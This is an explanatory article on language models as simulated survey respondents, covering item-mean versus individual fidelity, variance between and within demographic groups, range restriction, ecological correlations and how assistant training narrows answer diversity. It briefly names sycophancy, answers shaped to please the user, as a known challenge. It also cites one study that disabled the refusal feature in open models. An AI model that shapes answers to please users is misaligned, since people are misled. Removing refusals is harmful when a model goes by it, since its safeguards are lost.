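# Simulating varied human preferences with language models when survey samples are demographically homogeneous

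## Simulated survey respondents and what they are meant to reproduce

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a survey question in the role of a described person. The description, called a persona, can be a handful of demographic facts or the transcript of a two-hour interview. Researchers call a survey question with its answer scale an item, and a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample. They build silicon samples to find out quickly and cheaply how a human sample would have answered. Whether this works depends on which property of the human answers they want to reproduce. It is harder when the people in the sample are demographically similar, such as students at one university or customers of one shop.

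### One simulated interview

The name and much of the method come from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, published in *Political Analysis* the following year. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of American voters. In one test they wrote a mock interview for each of 4,270 ANES participants. In the example they print, the interviewer asks for sex, race, age and schooling, and the answers are male, white, 29 and high school. The man also says that he feels extremely good when he sees the flag flying, is somewhat interested in politics, is a strong Republican and voted for Donald Trump in 2016. The interviewer then asks whether he ever attends religious services, yes or no. The prepared text stops there and GPT-3 continues it, in this case with "yes". A program compares the output with the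 permitted answers and records anything else as missing.

GPT-3 writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, then picking one at random with likelier words favoured, so a second run of the same interview can end in "no". Argyle and colleagues avoided the random pick in a separate test on voting. They gave the model a first-person backstory of up to ten facts, ended it with the words "In 2016, I voted for", and read off the probabilities of the words that stood for Trump and Hillary Clinton. They counted a Republican probability above one half as a Republican vote.

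Some newer methods let the model answer in its own words. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes one called semantic similarity rating. Software measures how closely the model's reply resembles a reference statement for each point on the rating scale, then converts the similarities into a probability for each point.

Whatever form the answers take, the last step is to pool them. The standard procedure, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), treats each call to the model as one draw from the answers that people fitting the persona would give, and adds up the draws to estimate the population. Argyle and colleagues put the logic in terms of probabilities. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then

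P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

with the sum running over all backstories. Text from the internet over-represents some kinds of people, so a model left to itself would use the wrong P(B). Argyle and colleagues took the backstories from ANES instead, which left the model to supply only P(V | B), the chance of a vote given a backstory. The pooled results came fairly close. GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012, where ANES participants reported 40.4%. For 2016 the figures were 43.2% and 47.7%, and for 2020 they were 47.2% and 41.2%.

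Anyone who repeats the exercise has to make several small decisions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning effort to allow, how much demographic detail to give, and how to draw an answer from the scale. In the simplest commercial version, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey firm Verasight listed the demographic traits and party of each of 1,500 real respondents in a paragraph and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict that person's answer.

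### Who uses them, and the case for doing so

Market researchers use simulated respondents to try out products. Colgate-Palmolive and the firm PyMC Labs developed semantic similarity rating on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that the simulated answers ranked the products by purchase intent with about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same questions twice. Political campaigns are another market for simulated respondents. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters. The political scientists Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) ask in *Polling Without People* whether silicon samples can mimic the respondents of pre-election polls for the US midterms.

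AI developers want simulated respondents to provide preference data for training their systems and to stand in for users when testing them. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) adds another use: labelling material that could harm human annotators.

The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026) reports that the news site Axios had to add a clarification after citing findings that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. The findings came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru, with no people involved. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Code of Ethics* (2026) does not count generated responses as research participants, requires researchers to identify them as AI-made, and reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from humans.

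*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument in favour of simulation. It begins by noting that representative samples of people are hard and expensive to recruit, and that those who decline to take part may differ from those who agree. Simulation could also help researchers study questions that no experiment can answer, such as the effect of a national policy before anyone adopts it, and could supply training data for AI systems. It also costs little, as one of the three studies in Argyle and colleagues' paper cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

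Anthis and colleagues cite some strong results. In the largest test they knew of, covering 70 preregistered experiments on representative US samples, GPT-4's predictions of average treatment effects scored 91% on an adjusted correlation measure, compared with 84% for laypeople. Another team interviewed 1,052 people at length, put each transcript into a prompt, and found that the model predicted a person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person repeated them two weeks later. Anthis and colleagues add that most studies have tried only a fraction of the methods that might improve accuracy.

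They identify five challenges for simulation. The first is diversity, since model outputs tend to be generic and vary less than people do. The others are bias about particular groups, sycophancy (answers shaped to please the user), "alienness" (answers that look human but come from nonhuman mechanisms) and poor generalisation to new settings. For now, they recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm.

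That claim is modest, and the poor results reported in 2026 mostly count against a bolder one, that simulations can replace polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and are wrong especially often for Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races that November, synthetic data missed the two-party margin by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error), against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the answer, though the gap it reports is not enormous. The polling aggregator 50+1, which declines to collect synthetic polls, objects more fundamentally that going from 500 simulated respondents to 50,000 yields more draws from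 the same model and no new information about the public.

### Three levels of fidelity

An estimate of an election result and a prediction of one voter's answer are very different achievements. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate them by splitting every answer in two. The item mean is the average human answer to the item. A person's deviation is how far that person's answer lies above or below it. Three levels of success follow:

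- Item-mean fidelity: the average prediction for the item equals the human average.
- Distributional fidelity: the predictions also spread around that average as widely as the human answers do, and in the same shape.
- Individual fidelity: each person's predicted deviation also matches that person's own.

In this invented example, five people rate their trust in the local council from 1 to 5, and three models predict the ratings.

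| | Human answer | Flat model | Shuffled model | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ella | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Average error | | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Highest level reached | | item-mean | distributional | individual |

The shuffled model produces the right five answers but assigns each one to the wrong person. Its mean and spread still match the true values exactly, because neither depends on the order of the numbers. But the correlation between true and predicted deviations is zero. Multiplying each person's true deviation by the predicted one gives −4 for Ana (−2 times +2) and 2, 0, 0 and 2 for the other four, and these products sum to zero. A pollster who wanted only the percentages could use this model, but a researcher who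 used it to fill in Ana's missing answer would make the largest error the scale allows.

Ahn and colleagues ran the same shuffle on real predictions. GPT-4.1 had used detailed personas to predict the answers of 1,728 people to 133 items. The squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was 4.44%. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, repeating this 10,000 times, the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036%. The original predictions evidently contained some information about the individuals, though not much. Checking only averages or distributions would not have revealed the difference.

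Most published checks are of that kind. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as substitutes for human subjects. They coded the 52 empirical papers that favour the practice by the highest level each had tested. Thirty-five tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

The count needs some care. It leaves out 16 critical papers and 9 without experiments, so it describes how proponents have validated their work and not what the whole field knows. The coding rule is also strict. Argyle and colleagues did match predicted votes to real voters one by one, but with a single vote per person, and their paper therefore sits among the 35. (Of their mock interviews they say outright that they did not evaluate the match at the individual level.)

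Papers that tested at a higher level did not always pass the test, and several of the 11 found that the models' answers varied less than the human ones. The Colgate-Palmolive work, also among the 11, did better, but only when the model replied in free text. On its measure of similarity between two distributions, where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.92 with free-text replies and between 0.26 and 0.46 when the model picked a number on the rating scale directly.

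The six individual-level papers all average some measure of error or agreement over answers. The table shows why this is a weakness. The flat model, which uses no information about individual respondents, has a lower average error than the shuffled one, and that error does not look bad in itself. None of the six papers reports how well such a flat prediction would have done on its own data.

### Similar people, different preferences

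The members of a homogeneous sample share most of their recorded demographic traits, but they may still want different things. One person may like jazz and dislike cilantro, to borrow an example from Ahn and colleagues, while a neighbour of the same age, sex and income may have the opposite tastes.

The voting results of Argyle and colleagues show that people can share a demographic label and still differ widely in their preferences. Among people who called themselves strong partisans, GPT-3's predicted vote matched the reported one 97% of the time in all three elections. Among pure independents it matched 59% of the time in 2012, 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020, where guessing between two candidates would give about 50%. A sample of strong Democrats and a sample of independents are equally uniform in party label, but the Democrats nearly all vote the same way while the independents split, so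 the label predicts individual votes only among the Democrats. Party is itself a political attitude, so it usually predicts votes better than age or sex does.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and assign different preferences to people who agree but have different demographic labels. Neumann and colleagues asked nine models to rate, as men and as women, how harmful various claims were to specific groups. Some claims were deliberately trivial, such as that a circle is round, so men and women should not have differed on them. Seven of the nine models still showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes on these claims.

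If 200 people in a homogeneous sample share every trait in the persona, the model receives the same prompt 200 times. In an extreme case of this, Argyle and colleagues removed the backstory altogether, and the model predicted the same vote for every simulated voter. If the model draws its answers at random, the 200 replies can still differ, and with luck their average and spread may resemble those of the real group. But chance alone determines which reply goes to which person.

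## How variation divides between and within demographic groups

The 200 people who share one prompt illustrate an extreme case of a limit on any method that predicts answers from a person's demographic group, whether a language model, a regression or a table of averages. This limit follows from a basic statistical identity.

### The law of total variance

Let Y be a person's answer to an item and G the person's group. A group can be as narrow as the persona allows, for instance white women of 66 to 70 with a high-school education. Write E[Y|G] for the average answer in a group and Var(Y|G) for the variance of the answers inside it (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, or SD). The law of total variance is then

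Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|G]) + E[Var(Y|G)].

The total variance equals the between-group variance plus the within-group variance. The between-group variance measures how far the group averages lie from the overall average. The within-group variance is the average of the variances inside each group, weighted by group size.

Suppose people rate a new toothpaste from 0 to 100. Half are in a group that averages 45.5 and half are in a group that averages 54.5, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 8.9. Each group's average is 4.5 points from the overall average of 50, so the between-group variance is 4.5², or about 20. The within-group variance is 8.9², or about 80, which makes the total variance about 100.

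A predictor that knows only G must treat everyone in a group alike. If it predicts f(G), its mean squared error is

E[(Y − f(G))²] = E[Var(Y|G)] + E[(E[Y|G] − f(G))²].

A predictor that matches every group average exactly brings the last term to zero, but no choice of f changes the within-group variance. For the toothpaste, the best possible predictor therefore explains 20 of the 100 units of variance and leaves 80. Statisticians call the between-group variance divided by the total η² (eta squared). Here η² is 0.20, so the best predictions correlate at √0.20 ≈ 0.45 with the real ratings.

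Adding random variation to the answers does not get around the limit. Suppose a model draws each simulated rating from the exact distribution for that person's group, which gives it perfect distributional fidelity. Its draw for Ana still reflects nothing about her except her group, so its mean squared error is twice the within-group variance, or 160, and its correlation with the real ratings drops from 0.45 to 0.20. Giving everyone the overall average of 50 would produce an error of only 100, so a silicon sample that matches the population well can predict individual ratings less accurately than the overall average does.

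### How much demographic traits explain

η² is small for many questions. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) reanalysed ten datasets in which several people rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. For each dataset, they fitted a regression that predicted the ratings from the raters' recorded traits, with a separate baseline for each text. Most of the traits were demographic, though three datasets also covered attitudes. The traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings.

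Those percentages slightly understate how much demographics explain. The total variance in these datasets includes differences between texts, since some posts are more toxic than others, and these differences account for up to about 70% of it. Without them, the traits explain roughly 1% to 15% of the disagreement about the same text, based on Hu and Collier's figures. The regression also assumes that each trait has a linear effect and that the effects add up. It would miss a trait that matters only among older people, for example, which is why Hu and Collier call it a weak baseline. Still, most of the disagreement remains unexplained under any of these readings.

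Voting is the main exception. In the same analysis, personal traits explained 72% of the variance in the 2012 US presidential vote, but the predictors for voting included political attitudes and behaviour.

More recent figures for ordinary attitude questions resemble those for text ratings. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) computed η² for items from the 2016 to 2024 waves of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% in confidence in banks.

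Small shares like these can accompany gaps between groups that are easy to notice. Researchers often express such gaps in standard deviations, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) does for conservatives and liberals in a local survey. With two groups of equal size whose averages are d standard deviations apart, η² is d²/4. A gap of half a standard deviation, large enough to be newsworthy, accounts for 6% of the variance. Even a gap of a full standard deviation leaves three quarters of the variance within the groups.

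How variation divides between and within groups also depends on the survey question, and sometimes on who answers it. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), a small Llama model (an open model from Meta) predicted employees' job satisfaction and stress from their profiles. The paper describes stress as particularly idiosyncratic among older employees and those in leadership roles, probably because different organisations put them under different pressures.

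*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what the profiles leave out, using a US health survey that asked people what they had eaten in the previous 24 hours. Two 67-year-old white women with identical profiles might have eaten 800 and 2,200 kcal, and a model given only the profile cannot tell them apart. Among white women in the survey who were aged 66 to 70, weighed 60 to 70 kg and followed no special diet, intakes ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kcal.

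Some of that range reflects lasting differences between the women, such as metabolism, medication, income or cooking skills, which a longer description could in principle include. Some of it comes from day-to-day changes in what each woman eats. The same woman may eat little on Monday and a lot at a wedding on Saturday, so no description of her, however long, would predict a single day's intake exactly.

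A small η² limits how well demographics can predict an individual's answers, but not how closely a model can match the distribution of answers. A model that drew from the correct distribution for each group would match the whole population's distribution perfectly even if η² were zero. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) therefore go too far in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* when they read Hu and Collier's result as a realistic ceiling on how closely demographic prompts can match the distribution of human answers.

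### Missing information and misused information

A model may predict individuals badly because the profile lacks the necessary information or because the model misuses the information it is given. A better model can fix only the second problem. To distinguish these causes, researchers can fit a simple statistical predictor to real people's answers, using the same traits the model is given, and compare its performance with the model's.

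Chen and colleagues did this for four models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and two Llama models. They used half of the human respondents to build the simple predictors and tested on people from the other half. One predictor was a lookup table of the answers that people with given traits usually choose, and another was a logistic regression. The results for the two surveys in their study look quite different:

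| Share of individual answers predicted correctly | General Social Survey (US attitudes) | World Values Survey (63 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best language model | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Worst language model | 49.6% | 17.0% |

On the American questions, the best model matches the lookup table, and the regression does only slightly better, at 62.2%. The main obstacle there is missing information, because even a predictor trained on real answers gets more than a third of them wrong. On the international questions, the models had the same facts as the lookup table but did at least 11 points worse, so much of their error comes from how they used those facts. However, the lookup table had the advantage of being built from real answers to the same questions, which the models lacked. A firm that uses simulation because it has no human data could not build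 such a table.

The dietary survey also suggests that the model misused demographic facts. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the model only these facts in the prompt, its simulated intakes differed from the real ones by an average of 1,257 kcal, while real intakes averaged 1,766 kcal. After they trained the model further on intakes from the survey's earlier wave, paired with demographic facts, the error fell to 815 kcal. Demographic facts evidently held more information about diet than the model had extracted before this training.

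The most common misuse that Chen and colleagues found is exaggerating how much a group characteristic explains. Political views explain about 10% of the variance in real attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variance in simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the share is 1.5% in the real data and up to 67% in the simulated data. The researchers calculated that, as a result, a marketing team using the models to find the group most inclined to a given view would have picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases.

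Newer models still overstate how much of the variation in answers lies between demographic groups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as large a share of the variance in simulated answers as in human ones, with the highest figure from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports a similar effect for attitudes to retirement. It compares simulated people built from seven demographic facts with others built from a real person's survey answers. On one scale, the correlation between the answers of simulated people of the same age group and gender was 0.17 for those built from demographics and 0.02 for those built from survey answers.

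Exaggeration and neglect can occur together. Hu and Collier tested how well models used personal traits to predict answers to 21 election-survey questions. They tested each question with two sets of traits, so the share of variance that a regression could explain ranged from very low to high. Their best model, with 70 billion parameters, captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained. But where the regression explained less than 10%, the models' predictions often had almost no relation to the answers. Those models are several generations old. If current models show the same pattern, their predictions for homogeneous samples may often be just as poor, because demographic traits nearly always explain less than 10% of the variance in such samples.

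### Why correlations fall in a narrow sample

Suppose the toothpaste firm surveys only students at one university. The students differ much less in age, income and education than the public does, so their group averages lie closer together and the between-group variance falls from 20 to 2. Within each group, students disagree about toothpaste as much as the public does, so the within-group variance stays at 80. A model that predicts every group average exactly now explains 2 of the 82 units of variance, or 2.4%. Its correlation with the ratings falls from 0.45 to √(2/82) = 0.16.

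Its predictions about individuals are as good as before. In both samples they miss by 8.9 points (the square root of 80). The correlation fell only because the sample contains less of the variation that the predictor can explain. Statisticians call this range restriction, and a standard formula gives its size:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Here r is the correlation in the broad sample, r' the correlation in the narrow one, and u the predictor's SD in the narrow sample divided by its SD in the broad one. The psych R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the same formula in reverse, for recovering the broad correlation from the narrow one. For a perfect group-mean predictor it follows directly from the law of total variance. Narrowing the sample multiplies the between-group variance by u² and leaves the within-group variance alone. As shares of the original total,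 these are now r²u² and 1 − r², so

r'² = r²u² / (r²u² + 1 − r²),

and taking the square root gives the formula. In the toothpaste example u is √(2/20), or 0.32. Putting r = 0.45 and u = 0.32 into the formula gives 0.16 again.

*Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter on this kind of sampling, reports that scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate 0.66 in a real dataset of people who took both. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation is 0.43. The SD of SAT scores in that group is 0.51 times that in the full sample, from which the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41.

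According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the formula holds when the relation between predictor and answer is a straight line with equal scatter all along it, and when selection into the sample depends on the predictor alone. Survey samples can easily violate these conditions. Customers of a shop that sells only natural toothpaste chose the shop partly because of the preferences the survey asks about, so selection depends on the answers too. The scatter is unequal whenever some groups agree among themselves more than others, as strong partisans do compared with independents. In such cases, using the formula to correct a correlation from a narrow sample gives a rough estimate at best.

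A model that reaches a correlation of 0.16 on a narrow sample, such as students, is not necessarily worse than one that reaches 0.45 on a national sample. Comparing them fairly requires looking at their errors, or at how close each model comes to the best possible group-mean predictor for its own sample. Lower correlations also take larger samples to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16 at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 320 people, compared with fewer than 40 for 0.45. A small study of students can therefore easily miss a model's real predictive ability.

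### Correlations that come from pooling

The same arithmetic can flatter a model. If the toothpaste firm recruits only from two groups at opposite ends of the range, the between-group variance might rise from 20 to 80, and the same predictor would correlate 0.71 with the ratings. *Direct Selection* calls this range enhancement. The predictions still miss individuals by 8.9 points:

| Sample | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Correlation | Typical error |
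|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 20 | 80 | 0.45 | 8.9 |
| Students at one university | 2 | 80 | 0.16 | 8.9 |
| Two contrasting groups | 80 | 80 | 0.71 | 8.9 |

Averaging the answers within each group before correlating them inflates the result much further. W. S. Robinson showed this with 1930 US census data in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). The percentage of residents who were Black correlated with the percentage who were illiterate at 0.946 across nine regions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. Robinson called a correlation between group averages or percentages an ecological correlation.

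Regions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.619), even though foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate (+0.118). This can happen when immigrants settle mainly in places where the rest of the population has a high literacy rate.

Robinson also gave the equation that links the levels. Rearranged, it is

r = abR + w√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

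where r is the correlation across individuals, R the ecological correlation and w the average correlation inside the regions. The letters a² and b² stand for the η² of the two traits, that is, the share of each trait's variance that lies between regions. If both shares are 5% and the traits are unrelated inside the regions, an ecological correlation of 0.95 shrinks to an individual correlation of 0.05.

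Robinson added that correlations are certainly not larger in homogeneous subgroups than in the population at large. This is usually true because of range restriction, but Robinson's own figures for immigrants contradict it. Because R is negative and r is positive in those figures, the equation implies that the average correlation within regions is higher than the overall correlation of 0.118.

The idea predates 1950. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, relays a reminder that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike warned in 1939 against imputing correlations found for groups to the individuals in them. Researchers can easily repeat the mistake with simulated respondents, because correlating a model's average for each demographic group with the human average produces an ecological correlation. The perfect group-mean predictor scores 1 on that test in all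 three toothpaste samples, including the student sample, where it provides almost no information about which individuals like the product.

Pooling unlike items has a similar effect. Suppose answers about trust in nurses average 80 out of 100, answers about trust in car dealers average 20, and each set of answers has an SD of 20. A predictor that gives everyone 80 for nurses and 20 for car dealers correlates 0.83 with the pooled answers, although it uses no information about individual respondents. Subtracting the item mean from each answer before computing the correlation removes this effect, which is why Ahn and colleagues work with deviations.

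In Hu and Collier's results on a sample of toxicity ratings, an early version of GPT-4 explained 56% of the variance without any information about the raters, simply because it could tell offensive texts from harmless ones. When the prompt also described the rater, the model explained 53%. Someone who saw only the 53% might well conclude that the model had simulated the raters successfully.

### Uses of a homogeneous sample

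Narrow samples lower correlations, but Jager, Xia and colleagues defend their use in *Improving Generalizability of Developmental Research Through Increased Use of Homogeneous Convenience Samples*. Developmental psychology relies heavily on convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to recruit. The surest improvement is a probability sample, in which chance decides who takes part and everyone in the population has a known probability of selection. When researchers cannot afford one, Jager and colleagues argue, a convenience sample whose members share sociodemographic traits may support clearer generalisations than a mixed one, because researchers can at least name the population it comes from. A mixed convenience sample may contain a few people from each of many groups, all recruited haphazardly, so it is hard to say whom its average describes.

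Talarico (2025), in *The merits of undergraduate student samples*, argues that students can be ideally representative for certain research questions. But *Student Samples in Research* notes that a descriptive survey must represent the population it describes, and that generalizing even from one student body to another may be unreasonable.

When testing simulated respondents, a homogeneous sample makes it easier to isolate the effect of information beyond demographics. If everyone in the sample shares the traits in the persona, a model given only those traits cannot predict how individuals differ, so its expected correlation with their answers is zero. If the model is also given an interview or a person's earlier answers, any reliable correlation must come from that additional material. In a mixed sample, part of the correlation could come from demographic facts revealed in the interview.

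A demographically homogeneous sample cannot show how a model treats differences between groups. A model that makes political views explain 67% of the variance in confidence in banks would look no worse than other models if everyone in the sample described their views as moderate. The variance within one group also cannot substitute for the variance within another. Strong Democrats, for instance, differ far less in their votes than independents do.

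## Why a model gives similar answers for different people

Most personas are short, and the model never receives the details they leave out. Economists who simulate surveys of expected inflation usually describe each person by age, sex, education, marital status, income and location. Goldfayn Frank (2026), discussing such work in slides on the European Central Bank's website, objects that these traits explain very little of the variation in people's expectations.

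Experiments that add information to the persona directly support this cause. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford working paper, used models to predict people's incomes and how much they would want to be paid to give up various goods. Adding information beyond demographics made the predictions significantly more accurate.

A thin persona is only part of the explanation. Identical prompts can yield realistically varied answers if the model assigns the right probability to each answer and the researcher samples from those probabilities at random. In practice, both conditions often fail.

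### From probabilities to one answer

Suppose a survey has people rate their neighbourhood from 1 to 5. For one persona, the model assigns probabilities of 5%, 15%, 50%, 25% and 5% to the five ratings. A researcher can record the most likely rating, which is 3, record the probability-weighted average, which is 3.1, or draw a rating at random using these probabilities. If 200 people share the persona, the first method gives them all a 3 and the second gives them all a 3.1, so only the random draw can produce different ratings among them.

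Recording each person's most likely answer can also distort the average. If 55% of every group supports a policy and the model predicts that share exactly, the simulated sample will still show 100% support.

Temperature is a setting that adjusts how random the draw is. At temperature T, an option with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, lower values favour the likeliest option even more, and higher values flatten the differences. For the neighbourhood item the results are:

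| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest option | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Draw at T = 0.5 | 1% | 7% | 74% | 18% | 1% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Draw at T = 1 | 5% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Draw at T = 2 | 11% | 19% | 35% | 24% | 11% | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but it never changes how the options rank by probability. If the model favours the wrong answer, that answer remains the most likely at every temperature. Raising the temperature also adds no information about the people being simulated.

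Raising the temperature is also a clumsy way to correct a very overconfident model. Suppose people split 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no item and the model puts 98% on yes. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers that only to 87.5%. Reaching 55% would take a temperature of about 19, which would badly distort the model's answers to other items and turn any free text into gibberish. In the Stanford experiments, changing the temperature brought only marginal improvements.

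Models often favour the most common answers too strongly. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, compare the numbers that GPT-4 and people chose in a guessing game. Both favoured 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose the less popular numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues call this behaviour an "average persona".

### What assistant training changes

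To build a chat model, developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to follow instructions and to give answers that human or AI judges prefer. Researchers call these later stages instruction tuning or alignment, and do not always separate the two.

The largest test of their effect on simulation comes from *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and risky choices. The model predicts what percentage of a group chose each option. Its score depends on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting equal shares for all options scores about 0.

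Excessive certainty lowers the score most on items where people disagree. For example, if the equal-shares guess misses by 0.30 on average across a set of yes-or-no items, a model that predicts 98% yes scores 40 on an item where 80% of people say yes, and −27 on an item where 60% do.

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score at publication, 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Scores rose with model size, so current models may well do better. Reasoning before answering did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell to 39.46 when it could reason first, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when it was prompted to think step by step. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, also found that prompting for explicit reasoning worsened the match with human survey answers. Hu and colleagues speculate that deliberation makes the answers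 too rational for questions that people settle by rules of thumb.

To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, one study compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. It sorted the questions by entropy, a measure of disagreement scaled here from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when answers divide equally among the options. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, beyond which the tuned models did worse than the base models. On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so the range where tuning hurts includes most questions people would call divisive.

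The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.942. It looks nearly perfect partly because Hu and colleagues averaged the questions within each entropy band before calculating it, which makes it an ecological correlation of the kind Robinson described.

Their explanation is that the stages of training penalise different things. A base model incurs a large penalty whenever it gives a low probability to something a person actually wrote, so it has to keep some probability on minority views. Preference training rewards the model for producing good answers. The model loses little by never producing an acceptable but less common answer, so its probabilities can concentrate on a single answer. The results fit this account, which predates the benchmark. Hu and colleagues also estimated statistically that tuning helped on average, with a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following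 instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from lower entropy in the model's output.

The two kinds of model gave their answers differently, which complicates the comparison. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state the percentages in words, because tuned models did much better that way. The tuned models still lost on divisive questions. Because they stated percentages, the 40.80 measures how well a model can describe disagreement. Silicon samples normally rely on single draws instead, and tuned models are worse at those, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* indicates.

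Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether simulated people differ from one another or answer like repeated draws from one mind. People in an earlier experiment had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Murthy and colleagues gave the same task to small open models, with 150 simulated people per condition. If everyone shares the same associations, two answers from one person differ about as much as answers from two people, but they differ less if people have their own associations. The diversity measure is the gap between these two differences, divided by √2 and averaged over people and words.

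Humans scored 15.82 and no model came close. Temperature had only a small effect, as expected, because random noise makes a simulated person differ from itself as well as from others. Varying the prompt had about three times the effect. But starting the prompt with unrelated text or scrambled words increased diversity more than starting it with a description of a person, so much of the gain from prompting also came from noise.

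The study compared five pairs of models that differed mainly in preference training. The models with that training were generally less diverse, but the average difference was only about 0.5 points on a scale where people score 15.82. Preference training therefore accounts for little of the gap in diversity between models and people in this task.

In a second task, people and models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered it by about 0.08 in the models, and only a few models without that training reached the human level. The models also generally did not show more diversity about politicians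 than about animals. All the models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One model family was a partial exception to the pattern.

Results for larger models are mixed. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disabled the internal feature that makes models refuse requests in three open models. It measured spread as the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. This ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in OpenAI's gpt-oss, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 in Google's Gemma3. Disabling refusals does not undo the rest of assistant training, so these results hardly refute SimBench, but they do count against the idea that safety training in particular makes the answers similar.

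Paired comparisons thus give good support to the claim that assistant training narrows a model's answers on divisive questions, but the reason is less certain. Li (2025) found severe homogenisation in GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on abortion and immigration. Its proposed explanation, the "accuracy-optimization hypothesis", which is still a conjecture, is that models favour the most common answer because their training rewards being correct.

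### What an identity label brings up

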